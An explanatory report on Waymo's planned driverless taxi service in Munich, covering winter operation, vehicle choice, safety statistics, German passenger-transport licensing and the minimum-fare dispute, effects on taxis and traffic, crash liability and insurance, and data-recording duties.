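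Waymo says that heating elements and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear, and that its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. The company says each car slows down and brakes more gently when it detects less grip, and shares the road conditions it detects with the other cars in the city. Waymo also says it practises skids on closed courses and uses simulation to continue winter training in summer.

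This is a sensible programme. Outside experts think Waymo can adapt to snow with more training data and time, according to *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026). But a researcher named Zhu told Westword that nobody can anticipate every situation on a winter road. Zhu expected Waymo to err on the side of caution, which could leave more cars pulled over at the roadside.

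In November 2026, several Waymos in San Francisco couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The following week, the company stopped its service in advance because forecasters expected more storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Stopping early is safer than leaving cars stuck in the street, but it depends on a good forecast, and a snow shower can arrive with little warning.

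Snow sometimes stops nearly all travel in Munich, as in December 2023, when it closed the airport and halted trams and buses. Waymo could reasonably suspend service on such a day. The more important test is an ordinary winter morning, when there is slush on the side streets but taxis and buses are running. If Waymo pauses service then, it is still safe, but its passengers need another way to get to work.

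Waymo may not be able to decide by itself which weather its cars drive in. TNW pointed out that under the EU's type-approval rules, a system is approved for specific conditions, including weather limits. German law also requires a self-driving car to stop safely when it reaches its limits. The first approval for Munich could therefore exclude heavy snow, and Waymo could ask to extend it later.

A launch towards the end of 2027 would come at the start of the cold season, after only one full winter of tests in Munich. If that winter is as mild as Denver's was, Waymo will have to rely mainly on snow data from elsewhere.

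### Which vehicle will carry passengers

Waymo has not said which vehicle will carry passengers in Munich. There are three candidates:

- The **Jaguar I-Pace** is the electric car that Waymo has used for years. It runs the fifth generation of the Waymo Driver.
- The **Ojai** is a boxy electric van made for robotaxi service, with a flat floor and sliding doors. The Chinese manufacturer Zeekr builds it, and Waymo adds its sixth-generation system.
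- The **Hyundai Ioniq 5** is an electric car that also gets the sixth-generation system. Waymo began testing it in autonomous mode in July 2026.

The I-Pace is the most likely car for the first tests. Waymo shows it on its German website, and Kirstaedter cites a report that the first Munich fleet will consist of upgraded I-Paces. Its long-term use is less certain because Waymo received its last batch in 2025. *Waymo picks BMW's backyard for first EU robotaxi service*, an article by newmobility.news, says Munich could plausibly start with I-Paces and move to the Ojai later, but calls this speculation. It adds that the Hyundai would avoid the EU's extra duties on electric cars from China.

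Denver was similar. Waymo (2025) announced that it would bring both I-Paces and the Zeekr vehicle there, and the cars Chuang saw carrying employees a year later were Ojais.

The choice affects how far the American record applies to Munich. Waymo had already driven nearly 200 million driverless miles when it began driverless operation with the sixth-generation system in February 2026. The crash record to June 2026 covers 271 million. More than two-thirds of that record therefore predates the new system's driverless operation, and much of the rest probably also comes from Jaguar I-Paces. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* reports that the existing Jaguars will stay on the older technology.

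If Waymo uses I-Paces in Munich, the American record will cover the same kind of vehicle. But Waymo designed the sixth generation for harsh winters, so the I-Pace, which has the longest record, may be less suitable for snow.

If Munich gets the Ojai, Waymo can still use its map of the city and most of what it has learned about how people behave in traffic. But it can't assume that the car will perceive and move exactly as before. The new system has fewer than half as many cameras, in different positions, and Waymo has adapted the software to them. The Ojai is also shaped differently from the Jaguar and may brake differently. Recordings from the old sensors don't show exactly what the new ones would have picked up, so engineers have to convert them or collect new ones.

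The Ojai already carries passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Denver, and by late 2027 it could have a long record of its own. That record would be much more useful for Munich if Waymo published crash rates separately for each vehicle model and generation.

### What driving in Munich could prove

Serious crashes are so rare that it would take many years of local driving to settle whether Waymo is safe in Munich. Waymo hasn't announced a fleet size, but if it had 100 cars there and each drove 200 kilometres a day, together they would cover 7.3 million kilometres a year.

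If they have no serious crash in that year, their true crash rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. When an event hasn't happened, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about three divided by the distance driven, because a fleet that averages three crashes over that distance has only about a 5% chance of having none. For Munich, three divided by 7.3 million kilometres gives an upper bound of about 0.41 serious crashes per million kilometres, or one every 2.4 million kilometres.

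For comparison, Germany has about 290,000 crashes with injuries a year, in which about 50,000 people are seriously hurt and 2,800 die. Vehicles there cover roughly 700 billion kilometres a year. The table counts each serious injury or death as a separate crash, which slightly overstates the number of crashes.

| Outcome | German average per million km | Expected in 7.3 million km | Time 100 cars would need without one to match the average |
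|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.41 | 3 | 1 year |
| Serious injury or death | 0.075 | 0.55 | 5.5 years |
| Death | 0.004 | 0.03 | about 100 years |

A year without a serious crash would therefore show only that Waymo's rate is probably less than five or six times the German average. Average human drivers would have a better than even chance of covering the same distance without one. City streets have more crashes per kilometre than the national average, which includes the relatively safe motorways. But even if Munich's rate of serious crashes were twice the average, the fleet would need nearly three years without one to show that its own rate is probably lower than the city's.

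Injury crashes of all kinds give an answer sooner, but they also show why nobody should simply apply the American 82% to Munich. In the United States, Waymo had 183 injury crashes over 437 million kilometres, or 0.42 per million kilometres. This is almost the same as the German average in the table, but the two rates are too different in what they cover to show whether Waymo is safer than German drivers. Waymo's figure comes from dense city streets and includes very slight injuries, while the German figure includes motorways and leaves out crashes that nobody reported to the police. The German figure also counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved. A fair comparison needs a human benchmark for Munich's streets, counted the same way as Waymo's crashes.

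In tests before the launch, safety drivers will prevent some crashes, so a clean test record will reflect how the car and driver performed together. Engineers can simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

Local tests are much better at finding particular faults, because the cars meet the same situations repeatedly. If each of the 100 cars passes ten stopped trams a day, the fleet passes 3,000 in three days. By the same rule, 3,000 passes without a mistake would mean the error rate is probably below one in 1,000. That bound is still too high for a busy city, but a few months of error-free testing would lower it a great deal. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test, and a major software update could make it out of date.

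Waymo could publish such counts for tram stops, right turns across cycle paths and junctions without signs, along with the number of times a safety driver had to step in. Munich's residents would learn more from these figures than from the total distance driven. Waymo can collect counts for snow only when it snows, but it can send its cars through the other situations as often as it likes.

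## What the service would mean for taxis, public transport and traffic

A small Waymo fleet would make little difference to Munich's traffic, but it would enter a market where taxis are already losing passengers to cheaper cars booked through apps. The city tried to protect its taxis with minimum fares in July 2026, but a court blocked the minimum fares in October. If Waymo's service gets the same kind of licence as the cars that drive for Uber, the city will have few ways to limit the number of robotaxis or their fares.

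### The licence to carry passengers

The operator needs a licence under the PBefG as well as approvals for the car and the streets it will use. According to the law firm Rödl & Partner, authorities can license only the kinds of service listed in the Act. Robotaxis have no category of their own, so Waymo's service has to fit into an existing one or get an exemption for a trial.

| Licence | How passengers get a ride | Fares | Main duties or limits |
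|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | At a rank, on the street or by booking | The city's tariff, with some flexibility for booked trips | Must operate, carry everyone and keep to the tariff |
| Hire car with driver (*Mietwagen*) | By booking only | Free, unless the authority sets a minimum | Must return to base after a trip if no new booking has come in |
| Pooled on-demand service | By booking, with several parties sharing the car | Free above a minimum | Must combine trips; the authority can limit the fleet |
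| On-demand public transport | By booking, as part of the local network | Public transport fares, sometimes with a supplement | Must fit into the public network |
| Trial permit | Depends on the trial | Depends on the trial | Exempts a new kind of service from some rules for a limited time |

The hire-car licence is the closest match to Waymo's American service. Under the Act, the customer hires the whole car and decides where it goes. Waymo rides work the same way, since one person or group books the car and nobody else gets in. Uber, Bolt and FreeNow already arrange rides in hire cars in Munich.

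The duty to return to base would be a nuisance for Waymo, because a car that drops someone off in Schwabing and has no new booking would have to drive back to its depot instead of waiting nearby. This keeps idle cars off the streets but adds empty kilometres. Waymo could easily program its cars to obey the rule and use their location records to prove it. According to the city, many of Waymo's competitors ignore the rule.

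A taxi licence would let the cars wait at taxi ranks and pick people up without a booking. But a taxi has to accept every trip within the tariff area, which extends beyond the city limits, while a robotaxi can only drive where the authorities have approved it. If its operating area covered only the city centre, it would have to refuse trips to the rest of the tariff area.

Pooled services are a poor fit for Waymo. The Bundesregierung's *Novelle des Personenbeförderungsgesetzes* (2024) describes two kinds, one inside public transport and one outside it. Both became separate categories in 2021. To use these categories, Waymo would have to combine the trips of strangers or work for a public transport company, and its announced plan includes neither.

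The authority could use a trial permit to waive rules that don't suit a driverless car. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Act allows broad exemptions for testing new kinds of transport, including automated ones. That could help Waymo start, but the company would need another solution when the trial ended.

Waymo has not disclosed which passenger licence it or a partner will apply for. The licence determines whether the service has to follow the same rules as the taxis it would compete with.

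### Who grants the licence

Munich's public order department, the Kreisverwaltungsreferat (KVR), licenses taxis and hire cars. Its trade office handles the applications, according to the city's *Taxi licence* page. The city's *Taxi or hire car registration* page gives a processing time of three months, which is short compared with the vehicle approvals, but Waymo would have to allow for it.

However, the KVR might not make the decision. A hire-car company applies where it has its base, and many companies that work in Munich have moved to neighbouring districts. The share of hire cars operating in Munich but based outside the city rose from about 25% in 2022 to about 77% in 2025. Waymo's subsidiary has its address in Munich, but the company that runs the fleet could put its depot outside the city, where land is also cheaper. Every idle car would then have to drive out of the city to meet the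 duty to return to base.

Drivers of taxis and hire cars also need a personal passenger licence, but a driverless car has no driver to hold one. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste think that the AFGBV's requirements for the keeper and the technical supervision probably cover most of what the licence requires. That reading is sensible, but no authority has yet had to apply it to a robotaxi in regular service. If Waymo opens with safety drivers, they would presumably need the licence.

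The federal government is changing the PBefG in 2026, though only in small ways. Its package of bills to reduce red tape in transport would let authorities hold consultations on an application electronically, and let the federal states decide about the proof of expertise that taxi, hire-car and pooled operators must provide. The association Bitkom welcomes the direction in *Regierungsentwürfe zum Bürokratierückbaupaket Verkehr* (2026), but complains that authorities don't use the digital options they already have. The changes could make an application easier, but they would not settle which category a robotaxi belongs to.

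### The dispute over minimum fares

Munich's taxis and hire cars were already in a bitter dispute when Waymo announced its plan. Landeshauptstadt München's *Vollzug des Personenbeförderungsgesetzes (PBefG)* (2026), which the KVR wrote for the city council in April, reports that the number of hire cars in the city has risen from about 400 in 2015 to about 2,200, while the number of taxis has fallen by 250. Taxis are getting fewer spontaneous trips and rely more on regular bookings, such as taking patients to medical appointments.

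The KVR compared prices on typical routes over several months. On a short route, hire cars cost an average of 3% more than taxis. On the others, they were 18% to 35% cheaper. This hurts taxis more than the average price difference suggests, because when hire cars take long trips, taxi companies lose the income they use to pay for short trips, which they cannot refuse.

The city also misinterpreted a figure from Uber. Uber said in April 2025 that its fares would rise by 45% on average if Munich introduced the planned minimum. The KVR concluded that Uber's prices were 45% below the minimum, but they were about 31% below it, because a fare of €69 has to rise by 45% to reach €100. The minimum was a little below the taxi tariff, so Uber's figure implies that its fares were roughly 40% below the tariff. onvista's *München setzt Mindestpreise für Uber und Co. aus* (2026) gives the same average gap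 for ride services before the rule.

Talks with Uber, Bolt and FreeNow in December 2025 and January 2026 produced no agreement on prices. The minimum fares took effect on 4 July (Abendzeitung, *Münchner Mindestpreise*, 2026). The draft set them at €5.13 per trip plus €2.43 per kilometre for the first seven kilometres and €2.25 per kilometre after that. Operators and apps could not discount below the minimum, but trips booked at least an hour ahead were exempt.

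In early October, Munich's administrative court sided with five companies in urgent proceedings. It found the rule probably unlawful because it also covered trips that began or ended outside the city, where Munich has no authority over hire cars. The city immediately stopped enforcing it. The main proceedings are still open, and the mayor, Dominik Krause, wants to wait for the outcome and then see whether the city can revise the rule. The judges objected to the area it covered, so a version limited to trips within the city might be lawful.

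German law on minimum fares for hire cars is unsettled. Leipzig lost in court over the level of its minimum fares, and Essen had to revise its rule because parts of it were too vague. Heidelberg's minimum fare has applied since August 2025, and applications for hire-car licences there have fallen.

### Would the same rule apply to Waymo?

If Waymo's service has a hire-car licence and Munich restores the minimum fare, the robotaxis will have to comply with it too, but the city's reasons for the rule only partly apply to them.

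The KVR wanted to keep taxis in business, protect buses and trains, and reduce car traffic, and these aims could all apply to a large robotaxi fleet. It also wanted to stop hire-car companies from exploiting their drivers. It inspected 31 companies with drivers in 2023 and 2024 and found that more than 90% had broken labour or social security rules. The main customs office in Munich, which investigates illegal employment, reported that its cases had roughly tripled. Robotaxis have no drivers to protect, although the people who clean and charge the cars need the same protection as other workers.

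The level of the minimum fare is also a problem. The KVR justified tying it to the taxi tariff on the grounds that taxis and hire cars have similar costs, which is true as long as both have drivers. Waymo saves the driver's wage and instead pays for expensive sensors, software, supervision and a depot. It could reasonably argue that a taxi's costs are a poor guide to its own. A court might still accept the tariff as a way to protect taxis, but the city would have to defend it on that basis instead of citing similar costs.

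Vienna avoids part of this conflict. For about four and a half years, it has treated taxis and hire cars as one trade with one tariff, and companies can depart from the tariff by up to 20% for trips that customers book by phone or online. In such a system, a robotaxi would be another taxi. When Munich raised the idea of a single trade, most of the app companies did not support it. In 2020, several years before robotaxis became a realistic prospect in Munich, the city's research project EasyRide warned that rigid tariffs were making taxis uncompetitive.

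The EU's directive on platform work, which aims to improve conditions for people who work through apps, could also change prices. Member states had to put it into national law by the beginning of December 2026. If it makes drivers more expensive for companies like Uber, Waymo will find it easier to compete because it needs no drivers.

### What a ride might cost

The price of a taxi from the airport depends on which fare rules apply. Roeder's figure of €80 to €90 for a trip to the centre is a little low for a metered fare. The current tariff is €5.90 plus €2.70 per kilometre, so the trip of roughly 35 kilometres costs about €100 without surcharges or waiting time. Passengers who book ahead can pay less, because taxis have been able to agree fixed fares within a certain range since September 2023. The taxi tariff of Landkreis Freising (2026), one of the districts around the airport, also sets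 a fixed fare of €90 for one common route, the direct trip between the airport and Munich's trade fair grounds.

For the same 35 kilometres, the draft minimum fare for hire cars is about €85. A hire car that charges 40% less than the taxi tariff would cost €60. A ten-kilometre trip within the city would cost about €33 by taxi, €29 at the draft minimum and €20 at the 40% discount.

If the court's view holds, Munich's minimum fare can never cover the airport trip, because the airport is outside the city. A robotaxi with a hire-car licence could then undercut taxis by any amount on one of their most lucrative routes. The city lets its taxis wait at the airport under an agreement with the surrounding districts, so they already depend on this business. Waymo would first need an operating area that includes the airport and the roads to it. A motorway route looks doubtful for a first launch, given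 Waymo's current trouble with American freeways.

Roeder expects robotaxis to make rides cheaper. Competition may do that in the long run, but lower fares are less likely at first. A company with a small fleet can fill its cars at the going rate, so it has little reason to pass on what it saves on wages. Many people will also pay extra for the novelty or the privacy. Fares would probably fall only once Waymo had enough cars to need more passengers, or if a rival such as Uber's planned robotaxi service started a price war. Waymo might also offer an early discount to attract customers, but that would not show what the service costs in the long run.

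### Taxi trips and jobs

Waymo promised jobs in Munich, but no figure is available. Nobody can yet calculate how many taxi drivers might lose work either, because that depends on the fleet and on where its passengers come from.

Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week in the United States with roughly 4,500 driverless cars, or about 16 rides per car per day. At that rate, a fleet of 100 cars in Munich would provide about 1,600 rides a day. If all these passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or hire car, and a driver completes 12 trips per shift, the fleet would replace about 130 shifts a day, the work of around 185 full-time drivers. If half the passengers would otherwise have used buses or private cars, or not travelled at all, the fleet would replace half as many shifts.

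The fleet would also create jobs. If checking, cleaning and charging each car takes two hours a day, 100 cars would need about 35 full-time workers. Keeping two supervisors on duty around the clock would take another eight or nine. Waymo would also need managers, mechanics and people to deal with stranded cars, but the total would probably stay well below 185. The 12 trips and the two hours are guesses, and a careful estimate would need figures from Waymo's American depots. Still, replacing drivers would hardly save Waymo money if it had to hire as many other workers.

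The new jobs would also go to different people, because supervisors need an engineering qualification. A taxi driver could more easily become a supervisor's assistant, or a safety driver until Waymo no longer needs safety drivers.

Robotaxis would threaten some kinds of taxi work more than others. Patients on their way to dialysis often need someone to help them out of the house and into the clinic, which a robotaxi cannot do. Spontaneous trips between two addresses in the centre are much easier to automate, and taxis are already losing them to hire cars. Waymo could speed up this change, leaving taxis with more medical trips and fewer tourists. This might keep some drivers employed, but it would weaken the taxi as a service that anyone can hail at any hour.

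London's taxi drivers have similar fears, saying in Highways News' *London taxi drivers warn* that driverless cars could "run us off the road". The article also mentions possible losses of tens of thousands of jobs, but it doesn't show how that number was calculated and relies on another outlet's summary of the interviews, so it is evidence of how the drivers feel, not a forecast.

### Would robotaxis add to traffic?

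The effect on traffic depends on what passengers would have done without Waymo and on how far the cars drive empty. Even a ride that replaces a private car trip adds traffic, because the robotaxi has to drive empty to the pick-up point. Replacing a taxi ride changes very little, because taxis also drive empty between customers.

The table shows how many extra kilometres of car traffic result from every 100 kilometres with a passenger. It assumes that the trip is equally long either way and leaves out the time private drivers spend looking for parking.

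| Share of all kilometres driven empty | Every passenger would have driven | Half would have driven | None would have driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 km | 75 km | 125 km |
| 40% | 67 km | 117 km | 167 km |
| 50% | 100 km | 150 km | 200 km |

Every figure is positive, so robotaxis that carry one party at a time add to traffic even if all their passengers come from private cars. They could reduce it only indirectly, for example if a household sold its car and then made more of its other trips by train or bicycle. The Bitkom survey suggests that some people would give up a car for cheap taxis, but it doesn't show how they would then travel. If they gave up their cars, the city could replace parking spaces with cycle paths or trees.

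A fleet of 100 robotaxis might cover 7.3 million kilometres a year. Vehicles in Germany cover about 8,000 kilometres a year per resident, and even if the figure for Munich were only half that, the fleet would add only about 0.1% to the city's traffic. A fleet of 2,200, the current number of hire cars, would add between 2% and 3%. The increase would be higher in the centre on a Friday evening, when the streets are already full and demand for rides is highest.

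### Public transport

Munich wants public transport to account for 30% of all trips by 2030. Its Mobility Strategy 2035 also aims to reduce car traffic. In its paper on minimum fares, the KVR argued that cheap hire cars work against both goals, especially when several people share a car for a long trip instead of taking the train. It presented this as a risk and did not measure how many passengers had switched. It also expected higher fares for the city's 2,200 hire cars to have only a small effect on the climate, which suggests that the first few dozen robotaxis wouldn't do much harm either.

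Price also affects whether people choose a robotaxi over public transport. Someone travelling alone will rarely pay €20 for a trip that costs a few euros on the underground, but four friends splitting the fare may well do so, particularly late at night, when a robotaxi could spare them a long wait for a train. The loss to public transport at that hour would be small.

Waymo says on its Munich page that it is working with federal, state and local authorities on ways to combine its rides with public transport, but it names no project. It could, for example, discount trips that start or end at a suburban station, or show train connections in its app. Without such measures, Waymo will send its cars where they earn the most, which is usually where public transport is already good.

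The KVR made a similar point about companies that serve only profitable neighbourhoods. Waymo's test districts cover the whole centre but exclude most of the far west, including Pasing-Obermenzing and Aubing-Lochhausen-Langwied. The later service may still cover these areas, where residents would gain more from a new way of getting to a station than people who live above an underground line would.

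Driverless vehicles could instead run as part of public transport, though regular services are unlikely before 2028. One German trial, KIRA, already lets passengers book automated rides within public transport. Early results from a survey of 237 users show that most were men, most had jobs, and they already used several means of transport (Hauslbauer 2026, *KIRA*). They rode mainly to try out the technology or for leisure trips.

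Many of Waymo's first rides in Munich will probably be outings that passengers would not otherwise have made, so a survey in the first few months would exaggerate how much traffic the service creates. It could also make the service look less useful than it is. A survey a year later would be better, when people use the cars to get to work or come home from the theatre.

### What the city can control

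Munich's power to limit the size of the fleet depends on the type of licence. An authority can refuse new taxi licences if more taxis would endanger the local trade. It can also limit the number of vehicles in pooled services, although Germany's associations of local authorities asked for clearer rules on this when the law was a draft (Kommunale Spitzenverbände, 2020). Hire cars have no comparable limit, so their number could grow more than fivefold while the city looked for other ways to respond.

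A minimum fare limits a fleet only indirectly. It makes rides less attractive, but a company with enough money can still put as many cars on the road as it likes. The city has also admitted that it can't afford enough staff to check fares and companies properly. Checking one large robotaxi operator would at least be simpler than checking hundreds of small firms, some of which close after a year or two to avoid inspections.

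The city has more direct control over where cars stop. It can mark no-stopping zones and set up pick-up points outside stations and theatres. Taxi ranks are reserved for taxis, so a robotaxi with a hire-car licence would have to stop elsewhere. A car that waits in a cycle lane for even two minutes can cause disproportionate disruption. Waymo could program its cars to use only approved stopping places, whereas a city can't expect 2,200 human drivers to always do so. Passengers would then sometimes have to walk a little further.

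Getting data may be the hardest part. During the talks about fares, Uber, Bolt and FreeNow were reluctant to reveal business figures, but they were willing to compare records with the city to find unlicensed companies. The KVR was considering a written agreement on this. For robotaxis, the city would want to know how far the cars drive empty, where they stop and how many trips begin or end at a station. It could ask for this data when the state authority consults it about the operating area. It is unclear whether the authority could make such reports a condition of approval.

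The city had planned to use its own surveys to evaluate the minimum fares after one year. The results would have come in the summer of 2027, shortly before Waymo's planned launch, and would have shown how passengers react when app-based rides become more expensive. Since the rule was in force for only about three months, Munich may have to deal with robotaxis without that information.

### Noise during the tests

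Residents will notice the cars before anyone can ride in them, and some may complain about the noise, as Londoners did in June. Kirstaedter took the London complaints from other media reports and didn't say how many people complained or how loud the cars were.

The complaint is plausible even though the cars are electric, because electric cars have to make an artificial sound at low speed to warn pedestrians. That sound alone can be annoying when a car repeatedly turns round in a quiet street at night. Waymo tests around the clock, but it needs night-time driving mainly to test the system in the dark, so it could reduce the problem by mapping residential streets during the day and spreading its trips over more roads.

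Mapping is temporary, but the later service could also cause noise. Cars would come and go at the depot all night, and passengers would talk and slam doors at popular pick-up points. The state authority has to consider noise when it approves the operating area, so complaints during the tests could lead it to set conditions, such as a depot away from homes, before the service starts carrying passengers.

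## Who pays after a crash and what happens to the camera recordings

If a driverless Waymo injures a cyclist in Munich, the keeper of the car has to pay even if nobody made a mistake. The keeper's insurer normally covers the claim, so the cyclist doesn't have to sue a software company in California. Evidence is harder to get, because Germany's Road Traffic Act (StVG) gives injured people a right to some of the car's data but not to its camera recordings. Waymo has made several promises about those recordings, but it hasn't said whether US authorities could obtain them.

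### When a Waymo hits a cyclist

Suppose a Waymo with nobody on board turns right and hits a cyclist who is riding straight ahead. She breaks her hip, misses several months of work and needs a new bicycle. Under section 7 of the StVG, the keeper is liable for injury and damage that a motor vehicle causes while in operation. The cyclist has to prove that the car injured her and how much she lost, but not that the software was faulty or that anyone was careless.

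This rule is much older than driverless cars. It treats a motor vehicle as a danger that the keeper is responsible for, whoever is steering. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that even the greatest care could not have prevented. A software fault doesn't qualify, because it comes from the car itself. A hacker attack would be harder to classify.

The car's keeper can be liable even without a collision, for example if a cyclist falls while swerving to avoid the car, provided the way the car was moving contributed to her fall.

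An injured cyclist's own mistakes can reduce her payment. If she rode through a red light and a court holds her 30% responsible for a loss of €100,000, she receives €70,000. In accidents with motor vehicles, children under ten generally bear no responsibility unless they acted on purpose.

If a person is driving, the cyclist can also claim against the driver, whom the StVG presumes to be at fault. This includes Waymo's staff while they drive the cars to map the city. Once the cars have no driver, she can't make that claim, but she loses little because the same insurance would usually have paid it.

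### The caps and the insurance

The StVG caps how much a keeper has to pay without fault. For deaths and injuries, the cap is normally €5 million per accident, but it rises to €10 million if the car was driving itself. For property damage, it rises from €1 million to €2 million. Everyone hurt in the same accident shares these amounts.

Damages for a broken hip will not come near the cap, but damages for a severe brain injury could. Care that costs €12,000 a month adds up to €7.2 million over 50 years, before any discount for paying part of it early. This total is above the ordinary cap but below the higher one. If the cyclist can prove negligence, she can claim under general tort law, which has no cap.

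Every keeper of a car in Germany must have liability insurance, and an injured person can claim directly from the insurer. The ordinary legal minimum for injuries is €7.5 million per accident, but the keeper of a driverless car may be liable for up to €10 million. Many German car policies cover far more than the minimum, so this gap may not matter in practice, depending on the sum insured for Waymo's fleet.

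The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervision, the person who monitors the car remotely. This person isn't legally a driver, so the law doesn't presume they are at fault. The cyclist would have to prove a mistake, for example that the supervisor approved a manoeuvre even though the screen clearly showed the cyclist next to the car. If an employee makes a slightly careless mistake at work, the employer usually bears the cost.

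Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, examines liability under the StVG, product liability law and general tort law. In the cyclist's case, they work as follows:

| Claim against | What she has to show | Cap for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper, under the StVG | The car injured her while in operation | €10 million per accident |
| Keeper or supervisor, under general tort law | A careless mistake caused the injury | None |
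| Manufacturer, under the new product liability law | A defect caused the injury | None |

She can combine these claims, but she can't collect twice for the same loss. She would usually go to the keeper's insurer first because she has the least to prove there.

### Claims against the manufacturer

The insurer that pays the cyclist may then try to recover the money from whoever caused the crash. That could be Waymo if a software defect stopped the car from recognising her, or the carmaker or brake supplier if the brakes failed.

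This matters more if the keeper is another company that runs the fleet, such as Transdev, because its insurer then has a good reason to pursue Waymo over a software defect. If Waymo's German subsidiary is the keeper, a claim against its American parent mostly moves the cost between two companies in the same group, or between their insurers.

Product liability law is changing as Waymo prepares its service. A new EU directive makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective software as well as physical goods (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2024). Germany had to adopt it by 9 December 2026. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), describes the change as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989.

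The Bundestag scheduled the final vote on the product liability bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week, according to a press release from the governing coalition (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). In early December, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the new rules would apply from 9 December.

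The reform confirms that software is a product, and it could also help the cyclist prove her claim. Nicolas explains that courts can order companies to disclose relevant information, and that new rules on the burden of proof should make claims easier. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence or if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements. The AFGBV's technical rules could matter here. If the car had to keep a certain distance from a cyclist with right of way and didn't, she may not need an expert to find the error in the code.

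The manufacturer also remains responsible for what it does after delivery. Waymo controls the updates to its system, so it could be liable if an update introduces a defect or if it fails to supply an update the car needs to be safe. This is a practical concern, given the repeated recalls in the United States.

The old German law capped a manufacturer's liability for injuries at €85 million. The new rules have no cap, according to *Product liability extended*, a summary by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK). One cyclist's injuries would not have reached the old cap, but the same defect in thousands of cars could cause enough crashes to exceed it.

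Waymo and Zeekr, which builds the Ojai, are based outside the EU. In some circumstances, injured people can now also claim against the importer or another company in the supply chain. A cyclist injured in Munich would find it much easier to sue a company in Germany than one in California or China.

Which law applies depends on when a car is marketed or put into service. A correction to the directive, the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), applies the new rules to products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the old Act continues to cover products marketed up to that day. The test cars that reached Munich in September may therefore fall under the old law, while cars that Waymo puts into service for a launch in late 2027 should fall under the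 new one. A major software update could bring an older car under the new rules, because the directive can treat a substantially modified product as new.

None of this changes the cyclist's claim against the keeper. The new law mainly helps her if her losses exceed the cap on the keeper's liability, and it gives the insurer a better chance of recovering what it pays out.

### The agreement with Allianz

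In September 2026, Waymo announced a partnership with Allianz Partners, the division of the German insurer Allianz that provides insurance and assistance through other companies. Allianz Partners' *Press Releases* page dates the announcement to 16 September, while Tessier dated it to 15 September. The partnership starts in Germany, and the companies hope to extend it to other European markets.

Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, lists its four areas:

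- **Insurance and risk management** includes motor insurance for the fleet, general and product liability programmes, and new kinds of insurance for driverless services.
- **Digital claims handling** concerns how people report damage and how the insurer processes it.
- **Safety research** draws on crash analysis by the Allianz Center for Technology, which may publish joint research with Waymo once there are data from the service.
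- **Vehicle recovery** means collecting cars that have broken down or crashed.

Recovery matters more for a driverless car because nobody on board can push it aside or wait for a tow truck. A good recovery service would also help Waymo meet its duty to remove stopped cars that endanger traffic.

Allianz Partners describes a collaboration with Waymo "to develop" insurance, claims and research solutions, although the n-tv headline *Allianz versichert fahrerlose Waymo-Taxis in Europa* (2026) suggests that Allianz already insures the robotaxis. The agreement makes it likely that Waymo will have a major insurer when it applies to register its cars. It doesn't disclose the sums insured, the price or how much of each loss Waymo will bear itself, and it doesn't settle who the cars' keeper will be.

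The agreement cannot reduce the cyclist's rights either, because she isn't a party to it. It may speed up her claim, because if Allianz insures both the keeper and the manufacturer, it has less reason to delay payment while the two argue about whether the brakes or the software failed. But they could also settle that question privately, and the public might never learn what went wrong. Publishing the joint research would help, but Allianz would be studying its own customer, so outside researchers should also have access to the data.

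### What the law requires the car to record

A driverless car collects far more data than its keeper has to store. Section 1g of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, in the official text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data. They include the car's identification number, position, speed and acceleration, the times at which someone switched the driving system on or off, the software version, the weather, the quality of the data connection and any commands sent from outside. The keeper must also record which safety systems were active and what triggered them.

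The keeper must store these data when:

- the technical supervision intervenes;
- there is a conflict, such as an accident or a near miss;
- the car swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly;
- something disrupts normal operation.

Data on near misses could be especially useful because the American injury statistics leave them out. But section 1g doesn't define a near miss, so which events count depends largely on how sensitive the detection software is.

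| Who can get the data | What they can get | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|
| KBA | All 13 kinds, plus the supervisor's name and qualifications | Monitoring safe operation |
| Authority responsible for the operating area | The same | Checking that the area is suitable and the operator meets the conditions |
| Universities, research institutes and public planning bodies | Non-personal data, through the KBA | Research and other public purposes related to traffic |
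| People with a claim after an accident | The stored data they need for the claim, from the keeper | Making, settling or contesting the claim |

The third row could include the City of Munich, because it covers municipal authorities that plan traffic. The KBA may share the data with these authorities but doesn't have to. If it did, the city would learn something about swerves and breakdowns, but probably not how far Waymo's cars drive empty, because the storage duty applies to particular incidents rather than every trip.

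The StVG requires authorities to delete the data once they no longer need it, and no later than three years after the car goes out of service. People who obtain data for a claim must delete it when the claim is over or too old to pursue. Section 1g sets no storage period for the keeper, so an injured cyclist should ask for the data early.

The draft of this law was less precise. BvD (2021), the professional association of German data protection officers, warned that it would allow manufacturers to store data continuously and build detailed profiles of where people go. It asked for a closed list of occasions for storage. The final law improves on the draft by listing when the keeper must store data, but it doesn't expressly forbid storage at other times, so general data protection law has to set that limit.

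Section 1g also requires the software to let the keeper choose how to store and transmit data. This protects people who own the car they ride in, but in a robotaxi the company makes those choices, not the passenger or people on the pavement.

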